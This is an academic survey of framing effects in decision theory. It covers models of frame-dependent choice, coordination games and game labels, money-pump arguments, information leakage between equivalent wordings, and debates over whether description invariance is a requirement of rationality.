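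In this model, a frame is any observable feature that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Salant and Rubinstein's examples include the order of a list, a shop's default option, the number of advertisements for each product and the time left to decide. The analyst has to judge what is irrelevant. For example, a matchmaker who picks a man from the set *A* for a woman *f* also faces a pair (*A*, *f*). The woman is not a frame, because matching the same man with another woman is a different outcome.

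Suppose that an observer records what a person takes from each menu but ignores the frames. For each menu, the record then contains every option the person chooses under at least one frame:

*C*(*A*) = {*x* : *c*(*A*, *f*) = *x* for some *f*}.

Economists call a rule like *C*, which gives a set of options for each menu, a choice correspondence. For the driver, that set contains both cash and card, as it would if she were indifferent between them.

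Salant and Rubinstein prove that a single complete and transitive ranking still explains the record if two conditions hold:

- Salient consideration: under each frame, the person chooses the best option according to some ranking, which may differ from frame to frame.
- Extension to larger menus: if she chooses *x* from *A* under some frame and *y* from *B* under some frame, and *y* is also in *A*, then under some frame she chooses *x* from *A* and *B* combined.

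If the second condition holds only when *x* and *y* are the same option, the record still fits a transitive ranking, but that ranking may leave some options unranked.

Someone who orders the most expensive wine in a good mood and the cheapest in a bad mood meets the first condition but fails the second, even in its weaker form. She sometimes chooses the mid-priced wine when only one of the others is available, but never when all three are, so no ranking of the three wines fits her choices.

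A person who takes the first good-enough item in a list, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, meets both conditions. Suppose a woman looking for a flat takes the first one on the agent's list that is worth more than 5 to her, or the last flat listed if none is. Flats *a*, *b* and *c* are worth 9, 7 and 3 to her. She takes *a* if it comes before *b* on the list and *b* otherwise, wherever *c* appears. The record for this menu is therefore {*a*, *b*}, and the ranking that explains it puts *a* and *b* level, with *c* below them.

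This ranking fits everything she does, but it is wrong about what she wants, because it implies that she doesn't care whether she gets *a* or *b*, and so that the order of the list can't matter to her. The value of her flat is 9 if the agent always puts *a* above *b*, but averages 8 if the agent shuffles the list, because she then gets *b* half the time. An observer who drops *f* therefore loses the information that an agent would need to help her.

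In other cases, the record contains no information. Suppose a shopper multiplies each product's appeal by the number of advertisements for it and buys the product with the highest score. She will buy any product if it is advertised enough, so *C*(*A*) is always the whole menu. But someone who counts the advertisements can predict her choice. If product *a* has an appeal of 3 and product *b* an appeal of 2, she will buy *b* only when it has more than one and a half times as many advertisements as *a*.

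Salant and Rubinstein also consider someone who looks at the first *n* options she notices and takes the one she likes best. An observer who ignores *n* can't distinguish the order in which she notices options from the order in which she prefers them, because swapping the two would leave the record of her choices unchanged. An observer who knows *n* can distinguish them, since her choice between two options shows which she notices first when she looks at only one, and which she prefers when she looks at both. The model also makes the testable prediction that if she takes *a* after looking at both *a* and *b*, she will never take *b* from a larger menu that contains *a* when she has looked at everything in it.

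### Weighing the events on a list

An extended choice function treats *f* as a label with no structure of its own. Ahn and Ergin (2010), in *Framing Contingencies*, give it some structure for choices whose outcomes depend on uncertain events. Each of their frames is a partition, a list of events that do not overlap and together cover everything that could happen. The person has a separate preference relation for each partition, but one utility function *u* and one set of weights ν lie behind them all. The weight ν(*E*) plays the part that support for a hypothesis plays in support theory. If the description lists the events *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, and a policy pays *x*ᵢ when *E*ᵢ happens, the policy is worth

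Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ) × ν(*E*ᵢ) / (ν(*E*₁) + … + ν(*E*ₙ)).

Economists call this partition-dependent expected utility. Suppose that an insurance policy pays 100 dollars if a flight is cancelled, and that a traveller values each dollar equally. She might give these weights under three descriptions:

| Events listed | Weights | Judged chance of cancellation | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled; not cancelled | 1; 3 | 25% | 25 |
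| Cancelled by a strike; cancelled for another reason; not cancelled | 0.8; 0.7; 3 | 33% | 33 |
| Cancelled; delayed; on time | 1; 2; 2.5 | 18% | 18 |

The policy pays the same in every case. Splitting "cancelled" raises the policy's value because the two causes have a combined weight of 1.5, while cancellation as a whole has a weight of 1. Splitting "not cancelled" lowers the policy's value for the same reason. If the weights of the parts always added up to the weight of the whole, the description would make no difference, and the formula would reduce to ordinary expected utility. The parts can also weigh less than the whole, as Sloman and his colleagues found when they named only unusual diseases. Support theory rules this out.

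An earlier draft, Ahn and Ergin (2007), includes an extreme example. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that the chance of at least one head in two tosses of a coin is 2/3. Heads might come up on the first toss, or only on the second, or not at all, and he thought these three cases equally likely. The model represents him as giving the same weight to every event he lists. His first case covers two of the four equally likely results, so the right answer is 3/4. If someone had offered him a bet on heads followed by tails, he would have had to list that result separately and would have reached the right answer.

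Most people are less extreme. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked American business students how likely the Jakarta stock index was to close within various ranges, and the answers depended heavily on how many ranges the question listed. Ahn and Ergin suggest a compromise between a consistent probability μ and equal weights:

ν(*E*) = αμ(*E*) + 1 − α.

Suppose α is 0.5 and μ gives the highest range a 20% chance. If the question lists only that range and "anything lower", the weights are 0.6 and 0.9, and the student answers 40%. If it divides "anything lower" into four ranges with a 20% chance each, all five weights are 0.6, and she answers 20%. Someone who knows the market well would have an α close to 1 and answer about 20% both times. Consistent with this, Fox and Clemen also found that business students at Duke University were much less affected by the listed ranges when they estimated the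 salaries of recent graduates of their own school than when they estimated those of Harvard law graduates.

Suppose descriptions only ever become finer, as they do if a person can't forget a possibility once someone has mentioned it. Ahn and Ergin prove that her preferences then fit the model exactly when they meet two requirements. First, under each description, she must obey the usual axioms of expected utility, so the model can't explain the Allais paradox. Second, across descriptions, she must obey Savage's sure-thing principle. If two policies pay the same outside some event, her preference between them can't depend on what they pay outside it, and therefore can't depend on how finely the list divides the possibilities outside it. For example, the odds she gives to a strike against another cause of cancellation must stay at 8 to 7 whether or not the list separates delayed flights from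 punctual ones.

The model also assumes that a person who compares two policies keeps in mind every event that either of them lists. A traveller who reads the short and long versions of the flight policy side by side should value both at 33. She can value them differently only if she sees the short one first, though two travellers who each see a different version can also value them differently. The description of the outcomes has no effect on *u*, so the model doesn't cover the difference between describing outcomes as lives saved and as lives lost.

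### Choosing between programs

Ahn and Ergin still begin with a complete set of possible states of the world, which each description divides up in its own way. An instruction such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" doesn't come with such a set. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) begins with language instead. It assumes tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and basic actions. A person combines these into programs of the form "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *a* and *b* can be programs too, and has preferences between the programs.

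She also has a theory, which is a set of statements she takes for granted. One person's theory might include the statement that the sun will rise tomorrow, while a more cautious person's might not. Two programs are equivalent for her if they lead to the same action in every case her theory allows.

The main requirement on preferences is a condition called cancellation, which is unrelated to the editing operation of the same name. Suppose a commuter would rather always take the bus than follow the program "if there is a strike, take the bus, else take the train". The two programs differ only on days without a strike, so she seems to prefer the bus on those days. She should then like "if there is a strike, take the train, else take the bus" at least as much as always taking the train, because these programs also differ only on those days.

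In general, cancellation applies to two lists of programs that lead to the same actions, the same number of times, in every case the decision maker's theory allows. Roughly, she must not prefer each program on one list to its counterpart on the other.

Blume and his colleagues prove that a person who meets a version of this condition behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, for some set of states and outcomes that the theorist constructs from her preferences. If she can rank all the programs, the states can be the combinations of test answers that her theory allows. With *n* tests, there are at most 2ⁿ of these. If she can't rank some programs, the theorem uses several probabilities or several utility functions, and she prefers one program to another only when all of them agree.

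The choice between surgery and radiation shows how a framing effect fits into the model. One test asks whether 90 of 100 patients survive the operation, and another asks whether 10 of 100 die. The model treats them as separate questions unless the person's theory connects them. Without that connection, she has four cases to consider. Suppose that she assigns them these probabilities and compares surgery with radiation as follows:

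| Case | Probability | Value of surgery compared with radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements are true | 50% | Equal |
| Only "90 survive" is true | 20% | 1 higher |
| Only "10 die" is true | 20% | 1 lower |
| Neither is true | 10% | Equal |

If a doctor tells her that 90 survive, surgery looks better by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If the doctor tells her that 10 die, it looks worse by the same amount. She chooses surgery after the first statement and radiation after the second, and maximises expected utility both times. If her theory connected the statements, the two middle cases would disappear and she would have to be indifferent between programs that differ only in which statement they use, so the model would rule out the framing effect.

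Blume and colleagues propose measuring a person's framing bias by the probability she gives to cases where only one of the statements is true, which here is 40%. But her choices often fit many probabilities, so the measure may depend on which representation the theorist picks.

They also argue that the model captures the effect "for what we view as the right reason", namely that people don't treat the two statements as the same. This is convincing when connecting the statements takes knowledge. For example, a reader needs to understand baseball to see that a team with "a weak defence" has bad pitching or poor fielding. The argument is less convincing for the physicians in McNeil's study, who surely knew that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths. A defender of the model would have to say that a physician's theory contains only what she has in mind when she answers.

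A further version of the model drops the assumption that people recognise every logical equivalence, so it can describe someone who doesn't see that two complicated conditions are always either both true or both false.

The model's main practical advantage is that researchers can test it without knowing how people picture the options. When an experiment seems to contradict expected utility theory, the participants may have understood the problem differently from the experimenter. To test this model, a researcher needs to know only which programs people prefer. If the commuter preferred the program of always taking the train to the one her first choice committed her to, her preferences would be inconsistent with maximising expected utility under any set of states.

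### Ten blocks and a partner

In a game, a player also has to think about how the other player describes the options. Suppose two people who can't communicate each choose one of ten blocks, nine plain and one red, and win a prize if they choose the same block. In standard game theory, each block has an equilibrium in which both players choose it, and nothing favours the red one. Yet people are often good at finding the option that stands out, an ability Thomas Schelling made famous.

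Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory explains this by how players sort the blocks. In *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*, Bacharach and Stahl (1997) describe a player's frame as the set of features she has in mind, such as colour or shape. She sorts the objects into groups by these features, and can either choose an object that is alone in its group or pick at random from a larger group. A player who thinks about colour can choose the red block, pick at random from the plain ones, or pick at random from all ten. A player who doesn't think about colour can only pick at random from all ten.

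Suppose that a player notices colour, and that her partner notices it with probability *v*. If the partner notices it too and chooses red, choosing red is certain to match. If the partner doesn't notice it, red matches one time in ten. The overall chance is

*v* + (1 − *v*)/10.

If *v* is 0.5, this comes to 55%. If players who notice colour all pick plain blocks instead, the chance of a match is *v*/9 + (1 − *v*)/10, or about 11%.

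Picking a plain block is still an equilibrium, however, because choosing red is worse if the partner picks a plain block. To exclude this equilibrium, Bacharach assumes payoff dominance, meaning that players reject an equilibrium if another is better for both. He also assumes that a player who hasn't noticed a feature can't wonder whether her partner has, because to wonder whether her partner was thinking about colour, she would have to be thinking about it herself.

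The theory implies that players weigh how small a group is against how likely their partner is to notice it. Suppose two of the ten blocks are red, which 80% of people notice, and one plain block has a faint scratch, which 20% notice independently. If everyone who notices colour picks a red block, a player who sees both features has about a 42% chance of matching her partner. If everyone who notices the scratch picks the scratched block instead, and those who notice only colour still pick red, her chance is about 22%. She should therefore pick a red block, even though the scratch identifies a single block.

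Bacharach and Stahl report considerable experimental support for the general approach but mixed evidence for the extra assumptions about rationality. In games where the players' interests partly conflict, people often don't choose the equilibrium that is best for both. Bacharach and Stahl therefore offer a version that doesn't assume they will (the assumption called payoff dominance). Its simplest players choose at random between the groups they see, so a simple player who notices colour takes the red block half the time. A slightly more sophisticated player expects this. If half of the simple players notice colour, she chooses red, because it gives her a 30% chance of matching, compared with about 8% for a plain block. The explanation therefore depends mostly on how players sort the blocks and rather little on how cleverly they reason.

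Either version limits how well players can do. Two people who see only colour can't single out a particular plain block, so if both pick plain blocks, they should match only one time in nine.

### What the name of a game changes

The name of a game can also influence how people play it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. For instance, each might get 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 dollars and the other player gets nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

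*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports two experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, one with American college students and one with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Players cooperated more when the game was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game. The name had a far larger effect than expected by the people who had predicted the players' moves. They had based their predictions on the players' reputations, which did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

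A game's name changes neither the available moves nor the payments. It could make people want to cooperate, or it could change what they expect the other player to do. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* notes that the name in Liberman's experiments seemed to change players' expectations as well as their choices.

Expectations alone can change the choice of a player who wants to cooperate with cooperators, but not of one who cares only about money, because she defects whatever she expects. Suppose a player would feel as bad about exploiting a cooperator as about losing 4 dollars. Defecting is then worth 1 dollar to her whatever the other player does, and cooperating is worth 3 dollars times the chance that the other player cooperates. She cooperates if that chance is above one in three. If the name "Community" raises her estimate from 25% to 50%, she switches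 from defecting to cooperating, although her preferences haven't changed.

In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) separated the two explanations. They also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own move. If the name had made people want to cooperate, it should still have affected that player. The difference also disappeared when the players moved one after the other, so the second could see the first player's move and didn't have to guess it.

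*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) makes it hard to attach a fixed meaning to either name. In its repeated game, where players moved in turn, people contributed more when the game was called the Wall Street Game. The effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the belief-based explanation, but it also means a theorist can't predict a name's effect without measuring those beliefs.

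Beliefs may not fully explain these effects. In *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, Bernold and colleagues (2023) studied games where players contribute to a common fund, measuring players' expectations and how much they cared about others' payoffs. The labels had mixed effects, but both measures predicted contributions, and framing changed how strongly they did so.

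If the name gives a player good evidence about her partner, it matters to a rational assessment of her moves, so it is not a frame in Salant and Rubinstein's sense. The name is then more like the woman in the matchmaker's problem.

### When any frame can have any effect

Analysts who can choose the frames after seeing the choices can explain almost anything. Salant and Rubinstein prove this for their own model. An analyst can start with any record of what a person sometimes chooses from each menu, however erratic, and give each option its own frame, such as a poster recommending it. If the person sometimes chooses the recommended option from a menu, the analyst assumes that she does so when she sees that poster. Otherwise, the analyst assumes that she chooses one of the options she sometimes chooses from that menu. The resulting extended choice function reproduces the record exactly.

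Observing the frames helps the analyst only a little. An unrestricted extended choice function then allows any choices except different ones from the same menu under the same frame, and the analyst can usually find some detail that changed between the two choices. Its predictions have to come from further restrictions, such as requiring attention and preference each to follow a fixed order.

The flight policy shows why these restrictions matter. It involves three basic events, namely a strike, another cause of cancellation, and no cancellation. Some set of weights fits any nonzero chances the traveller gives under the different groupings of these events, so the values of 25 and 33 don't test Ahn and Ergin's formula. If the insurer also separates delayed flights from punctual ones, there are four basic events. The model then has 13 freely chosen weights to account for 22 independent probabilities,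 so the traveller's answers can contradict it.

Variable frame theory leaves the theorist free to decide which features players might notice. Bacharach and Stahl discuss bottles that all differ in colour, so that no colour seems to stand out. But if one is reddish and the rest are shades of green, players might sort them into reddish and greenish, which makes the reddish one the obvious choice. If two players matched on a plain block more often than the theory predicted, a theorist could say that they had both noticed a scratch. *Learning frames* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2021) reduces this freedom by modelling how players learn from their results which ways of sorting to use. The model fits the main patterns in earlier coordination experiments.

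Blume and his colleagues face the same difficulty with a person's theory. Whenever she treats two equivalent statements differently, an analyst can attribute to her a theory that omits the connection between them. Cancellation still restricts her choices under each wording, but it no longer requires her choices under one wording to agree with those under the other.

Independent measurements would restrict the analyst further. Tversky and Koehler asked people to rate the strength of professional basketball teams and, separately, to judge the chance that one team would beat another at home. Used as weights, the ratings accounted for 97% of the variation in the judged chances. Such a test requires the researcher to know which events people had in mind. *Framing and Ambiguity* (Safonov, 2023) addresses the harder case in which the researcher cannot observe the frame.

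## Whether choosing differently under two descriptions is irrational

A model that takes the frame as an input can describe a driver who pays by card under one petrol sign and in cash under the other, but it doesn't show whether she is making a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman thought she was. They concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate", meaning that no single theory can be right about both how people ought to choose and how they do choose.

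Tversky and Kahneman argue that a normative theory of choice must include description invariance, because rewording the options without changing any outcome gives nobody a reason to choose differently. They also argue that a descriptive theory must leave it out, because people violate it often and predictably. Theorists had responded to the Allais paradox by weakening independence, but Tversky and Kahneman considered invariance indispensable to rational choice and so thought it could not be weakened in the same way.

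An example from Thomas Schelling shows what is wrong with giving different answers under two descriptions. A tax code can treat the childless family as normal and give parents an exemption, or treat the family with two children as normal and charge the childless a premium. Schelling's students rejected a larger exemption for rich parents than for poor ones, but they wanted the childless rich to pay a larger premium than the childless poor. The exemption and the premium are the same sum. If rich families pay 20,000 dollars without children and 18,000 with two, the difference is 2,000 dollars whether it is called an exemption or a premium. The students wanted this difference to be larger for the rich than for the poor under one description but not under the other, so no tax table could satisfy them.

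### Paying to swap back and forth

In most framing experiments, a participant doesn't have to settle on one answer, as someone writing a tax table does, and she could answer each version differently without any obvious harm. The exploitation argument is that this inconsistency can still cost her money.

In a dollar version of the 1979 bonus problems, Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to imagine being 300 dollars richer and then choose between a sure gain of 100 dollars and an even chance of gaining 200 or nothing. Another 128 people imagined being 500 dollars richer and chose between a sure loss of 100 and an even chance of losing 200 or nothing. Counting the initial amount, both problems offer a choice between 400 extra dollars for certain and an even chance of 300 or 500. In the first group, 72% chose the sure option, compared with 36% in the second.

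Suppose that one woman has both majority preferences and currently holds the gamble. A trader can then proceed as follows:

1. He describes her position as 300 dollars with something to gain. She prefers the sure option, and pays him 1 dollar to swap.
2. He describes the same position as 500 dollars with something to lose. She now prefers the gamble, and pays him 1 dollar to swap back.

She now has the gamble she started with and 2 dollars less, and the trader can repeat the swaps. She would have accepted much higher fees. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula, with unweighted probabilities, she would pay up to 9 dollars for the first swap and about 7 for the second.

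The cycle works only if she has both preferences herself, whereas the experiment put each problem to a different group, and only if they are strong enough for her to pay for a swap. She must also accept each description the trader gives, even after hearing the other one, infer nothing from his choice of words, and judge each trade without thinking about the last. Most people would probably notice that they were losing money after a round or two, as they would with the money pump that economists use to defend transitivity.

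A more realistic danger is that a seller words an offer once, using the description that leads the buyer to the option that earns him most. But whether she loses anything depends on which of her two preferences was mistaken, and the cycle doesn't show which one was. It also doesn't show that both wordings gave her the same facts, or that she had a settled preference to begin with. Critics of Tversky and Kahneman have questioned both assumptions.

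### Whether the wordings are equivalent

In some studies, including Anton Kühberger's from 1995, the framing effect disappeared when people read both how many the sure programme would save and how many would die. DeKay's larger experiment still found an effect, so missing numbers can't be the whole explanation.

*Framing and Rationality* (Karayer, 2024) describes a 2001 experiment in which James Druckman told one group both how many people would be saved and how many would die under each outcome. In that group, 43.6% chose the sure programme, compared with 68.1% of those who read only about lives saved and 22.8% of those who read only about deaths. Leaving out either number changed the share choosing the sure programme by more than 20 percentage points.

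David Mandel (2014) offered a different reason to doubt the equivalence. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" often means that at least 200 will be. Suppose a reader takes it this way and expects about 300 survivors. The sure programme is then better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If she reads "400 people will die" as at least 400 and expects about 500 deaths, the sure programme saves only 100 and the gamble is better. She reverses her choice although she is trying to save as many people as possible both times. Mandel found that the effect vanished when the problem specified exact numbers, and that most people spontaneously read the usual wording as "at least".

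The complete descriptions in DeKay's experiment count against the "at least" reading as a full explanation. If at least 200 of 600 people live and at least 400 die, then exactly 200 live and exactly 400 die. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) add that this reading is implausible for money gambles. Hardly anyone told of a sure gain of 100 dollars supposes that it might be more. Yet the share choosing the sure option differed by 36 percentage points between the two money problems.

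The two versions of the disease problem differ only in wording, while those of the money problems, like the 1979 versions, also differ in the starting sum. Tversky and Kahneman found that changing the starting sum by 200 dollars had little or no effect if the gains and losses stayed the same, though people might still mind having to give money back.

The linguist Bart Geurts argued in 2011 that the two wordings differ in meaning even if the numbers are exact. Phrases with the same meaning should be interchangeable in a longer sentence, but "it's good that 200 people will be saved" makes sense, while "it's good that 400 people will die" sounds monstrous. McKenzie and his colleagues, who are otherwise sympathetic to such critics, doubt that this bears on rationality. A difference in meaning matters to a decision only if the reader learns something different from each wording.

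### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Readers can learn different things from two logically equivalent wordings. Sher and McKenzie, in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, point out that experimenters tend to treat a frame as if they had implanted it in the participant's brain. Outside experiments, speakers usually have a reason for the words they choose. When a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings conveys relevant facts or attitudes, psychologists call this information leakage. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can learn the same things from each, both from its content and from the speaker's choice to use it.

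Suppose that half of all new treatments are better than the usual one and half are worse. Suppose also that doctors describe the better ones by their survival rate 80% of the time and the worse ones 50% of the time, and otherwise give the mortality rate. A patient who hears a survival rate should then put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. If she hears a mortality rate, she should put it at 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, so she would be wrong to ignore the wording.

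The argument depends on whether speakers have such habits. A 1989 experiment found that people playing research supervisors gave a team more money if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. In 2006 Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie instead gave people background information about an impressive team or a poor one, and asked them to describe its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention successes when the team was impressive. A supervisor who gives more money to a team with "30 successes" is therefore responding to a real pattern in how people talk.

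Another of their experiments tested whether listeners pick up such hints without knowing that anyone is studying them. Each participant sat in front of a full cup and an empty one, and was asked to pour water from one into the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups were now half full, so either fit the request. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full.

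To test whether these inferences produce framing effects, Leong and colleagues (2017) described a basketball player as either making 40% of his shots or missing 60%. People valued him more highly under the first description. A second group estimated how well a typical player shoots, and tended to give a lower figure if they had read about shots made. A third group read both of the player's percentages, so that his record was not framed either way, along with one of these estimates. Their ratings differed in the same way as the first group's. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of a medical treatment.

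Kahneman and Tversky compared framing effects to perceptual illusions, and McKenzie and his colleagues use the same comparison to defend most framing effects. In a well-known drawing by Roger Shepard, two identical tabletops look different in length because viewers see the page as a scene with depth, which would be the right way to see real tables. McKenzie and his colleagues cite a man who recovered his sight after 40 years of blindness and was not fooled by the drawing, because he had trouble seeing depth at all. They consider most framing effects to be neither errors, which violate a norm in an artificial task, nor mistakes, which do harm in ordinary life, a distinction they take from the psychologist David Funder.

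This defence is convincing for attribute framing, such as describing beef by its lean or fat content, but it has limits. In an experiment, participants see a randomly assigned label, so the label carries no information, even if they have no way of knowing that. In a shop, the seller may print "75% lean" on every packet, good or bad. Karayer therefore argues that framing is more like a game between a speaker and a listener than a decision made alone. A buyer who understands the seller's motives should give the label little weight.

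The defence works less well for risky choices, because the same wording applies to both options. An official who talks about lives saved may be hinting that matters are going well, but that hint applies equally to the gamble and the sure programme. To justify the usual reversal, a defender would have to identify a circumstance that both leads speakers to talk about gains and makes the safe option better. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry left open whether such a circumstance exists. In 2025 McKenzie and his colleagues still knew of no study that had established one.

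### Preferences with gaps

For risky choices, McKenzie and his colleagues rely on a different argument. Description invariance rules out a change of choice because, if one option is better, a person who chooses differently under two wordings must choose the worse one at least once. This assumes that her preferences rank the two options. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked, and it is not obvious that a theory of rational choice should forbid this. For example, someone may value a hat at between 10 and 20 dollars without having an exact price at which she would stop wanting it.

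The same imprecision can affect how a person weighs one feature against another. Suppose a woman scores flats for location and size. She thinks a point for location is worth between two and three points for size, but can't be more exact. Flat A scores 5 for location and 5 for size, and flat B scores 4 and 7.5. The last column shows flat A with slightly more space, which raises its score for size to 5.2.

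| Value of a point for location | Flat A | Flat B | Flat A, slightly improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 15.5 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 19.5 | 20.2 |

Flat B is better at one end of her range and flat A at the other, so her values don't rank them. She isn't indifferent between them, because then even the slightest improvement to flat A would make it better than flat B, and the improved flat A is still not clearly better. If she takes flat A when the advertisement begins with the location, and flat B when it begins with the size, neither choice goes against anything she values.

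She also escapes the trader, because she has no reason to pay for a swap between flats she doesn't rank. But free swaps could leave her worse off. She could trade the improved flat A for flat B, and then flat B for the original flat A, without either swap going against her own ranking. To avoid this, she has to remember what she has already given up. McKenzie and his colleagues accept that incomplete preferences make a person's past choices matter in this way. They suggest that people protect themselves by treating an arbitrary first choice as a precedent for later ones.

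This excuses framing effects in some choices more than in others. Surgery and radiation differ in the immediate risk and in the chance of living for five years, and many patients may have no exact rate at which they would trade one for the other. That is harder to believe of the PhD students who registered late for the economics conference, since they paid 50 dollars more for the same place. A few may have valued the extra time to decide, but that time was worth the same under either label.

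The disease problem is unusual because both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about the average number of survivors is indifferent between them, and may choose either one under any wording, even if her preferences are complete. If the sure programme saved 210 people instead, she would have a reason to choose it every time. If people's choices still changed with the wording, someone defending those choices as rational would have to argue that people attach some value to certainty, or to the chance of saving everyone, and haven't settled how much.

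That argument doesn't apply to the problem with two decisions, in which 73% of students chose a pair of gambles that left them 10 dollars worse off in every case than another available pair. Dominance, the rule against choosing such a pair, doesn't assume complete preferences. McKenzie and his colleagues acknowledge this exception, but doubt that people meet such carefully matched gambles in ordinary life. Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem makes the exception harder to dismiss, because it shows that nearly anyone who brackets narrowly would make a dominated choice in some pair of decisions.

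Incomplete preferences also can't explain why the wording moves so many people in the same direction. They make the choices permissible, but psychology has to explain the pattern. Unless researchers can measure the gaps in people's preferences independently, a defender could cite such gaps to excuse almost any reversal. McKenzie and his colleagues respond that the burden of proof is on whoever criticizes the choice. To show that a choice was bad, a researcher needs to know what the person wants, and a consistency test doesn't reveal that.

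### When values conflict

Some gaps in a person's preferences come from conflict between values rather than vagueness about them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt he should leave France to fight the Nazis but also felt he should stay with his mother. Each duty gave him a clear ranking of the two options, but the rankings were opposite, and he had no principle for deciding between them.

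In *Understanding Action* (1991), the philosopher Frederic Schick argued that explaining what a person does requires knowing how she sees the act, as well as her beliefs and desires. One of his examples is George Orwell, who had gone to Spain to shoot fascists but held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers. Orwell's beliefs about the man's allegiance had not changed, but he now saw him as a fellow creature, and he did not want to shoot a fellow creature. On Schick's view, a person can know that two descriptions fit the same act, want to do it under one but not the other, and still be rational.

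José Luis Bermúdez developed this into a general defence of some framing effects in *Frame It Again* (2020) and in a later article. He uses the example of Macbeth, who would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty to the king, and would rather do his duty than murder the king. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering the king. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, because they form a circle only if we treat the two descriptions as one option. He thinks they can be rational when each description draws attention to a real reason, and that a person who can compare what different descriptions bring out understands her situation better than someone who can see it in only one way.

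A defender of invariance could object that Macbeth has one act to evaluate, which would both bring him a crown and be a murder. Once he knows both facts, he should weigh them together, without ignoring one because he is thinking of the other. On this view, looking at the act from several angles is a good way to prepare for a decision, but the decision should take them all into account. The preferences Bermúdez describes also offer Macbeth no guidance, since he must either kill Duncan or not. In the play, it is largely Lady Macbeth who supplies the flattering description, and invariance is meant to guard against this kind of influence.

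Bermúdez could answer that some reasons can't be put on a common scale, so Macbeth can't follow the instruction to weigh them together. But we can describe that situation with a smaller change to the theory, by allowing preferences to be incomplete. Macbeth ranks the options one way by ambition and the other way by loyalty, so he has no overall preference yet. We don't have to say that he both prefers killing Duncan to doing his duty and prefers doing his duty to killing Duncan.

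McKenzie and his colleagues are cautious for other reasons. They think the theory of rational choice under unresolved conflict is far from settled, and that it would take a lot of work to show that any particular framing effect reflects the flexibility Bermúdez admires. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and does not use it to explain the disease problem. In that problem, a student who reads only one version and answers within a minute has hardly compared two perspectives.

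### The order in which considerations come up

Natalie Gold and Christian List explain how conflicting principles can produce a framing effect in someone who reasons logically at every step. *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004) models a person who considers background propositions one at a time before deciding whether to accept a target proposition, such as "the sure programme is better". If the propositions she has already accepted settle the next one, she accepts what they imply. Otherwise, she follows her initial inclination.

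In the disease problem, she might be inclined to accept both of these:

- It would be wrong to risk saving nobody when we could save 200 people for certain.
- It would be wrong to condemn 400 people to certain death when we might save everyone.

When the options are described in terms of lives saved, she thinks of the first proposition, infers that the sure programme is better, and reasons no further. When they are described in terms of deaths, she thinks of the second and infers that the gamble is better. Each answer follows from a proposition she sincerely accepts.

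Gold and List argue that a framing effect occurs exactly when two conditions hold. The different presentations must lead the person to consider the propositions in a different order, which psychologists can test. The different orders must also lead to different decisions on the target proposition, which is a matter of logic. The second condition holds when her initial inclinations are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that their implications contradict each other even if the inclinations don't do so openly. This can happen because people don't accept everything that follows from what they accept, as deductive closure would require.

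This account puts the fault in the principles the person held before she read the options. The wording only determines which principle she applies first, and someone with consistent principles would reach the same answer whatever the order. But deductive closure is a very demanding standard, since nobody works out all the consequences of her views, so violating it is less serious than choosing on the basis of a word. In Blume and colleagues' model, a person changes her choice because she doesn't connect two equivalent statements, whereas Gold and List's reasoner may know that 200 survivors means 400 deaths.

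People who kept to the principles they had already accepted would give the same answer to both versions of a problem. Some do, but Kahneman and Tversky described people who still wanted to answer the versions differently after rereading both. Those people may have found both principles convincing at once. If so, the order in which they saw the versions no longer explains their answers, and they need to give up one of the principles or decide which takes priority.

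### What people say on reflection

Tversky and Kahneman's case for invariance depends partly on what people think of having chosen differently under two descriptions. In 2000 Kahneman wrote that people should consider both versions and judge for themselves whether the differences justify different choices. Two years later he wrote that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them". McKenzie and his colleagues point out that neither he nor Tversky published data on how many people feel this way.

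In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (1989), Deborah Frisch asked people to answer both versions of a problem, then compare them and decide whether they should be treated the same. In 1993 she reported two experiments that included the disease problem. Among the people whose answers had changed with the wording, 69% in the first experiment and 47% in the second said the two versions should be treated alike. By Kahneman's own test, those people were inconsistent and the rest were not.

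McKenzie, Sher and two colleagues tested whether people accept invariance more readily once it is explained to them. They ran three experiments, which the 2025 paper describes as still in preparation. In the first, a doctor could say that a treatment cured 80% of patients or that 20% remained sick, and a pie chart showed that these were the same result. Just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's wording. Reading an argument for invariance, an argument about information leakage or both made no significant difference.

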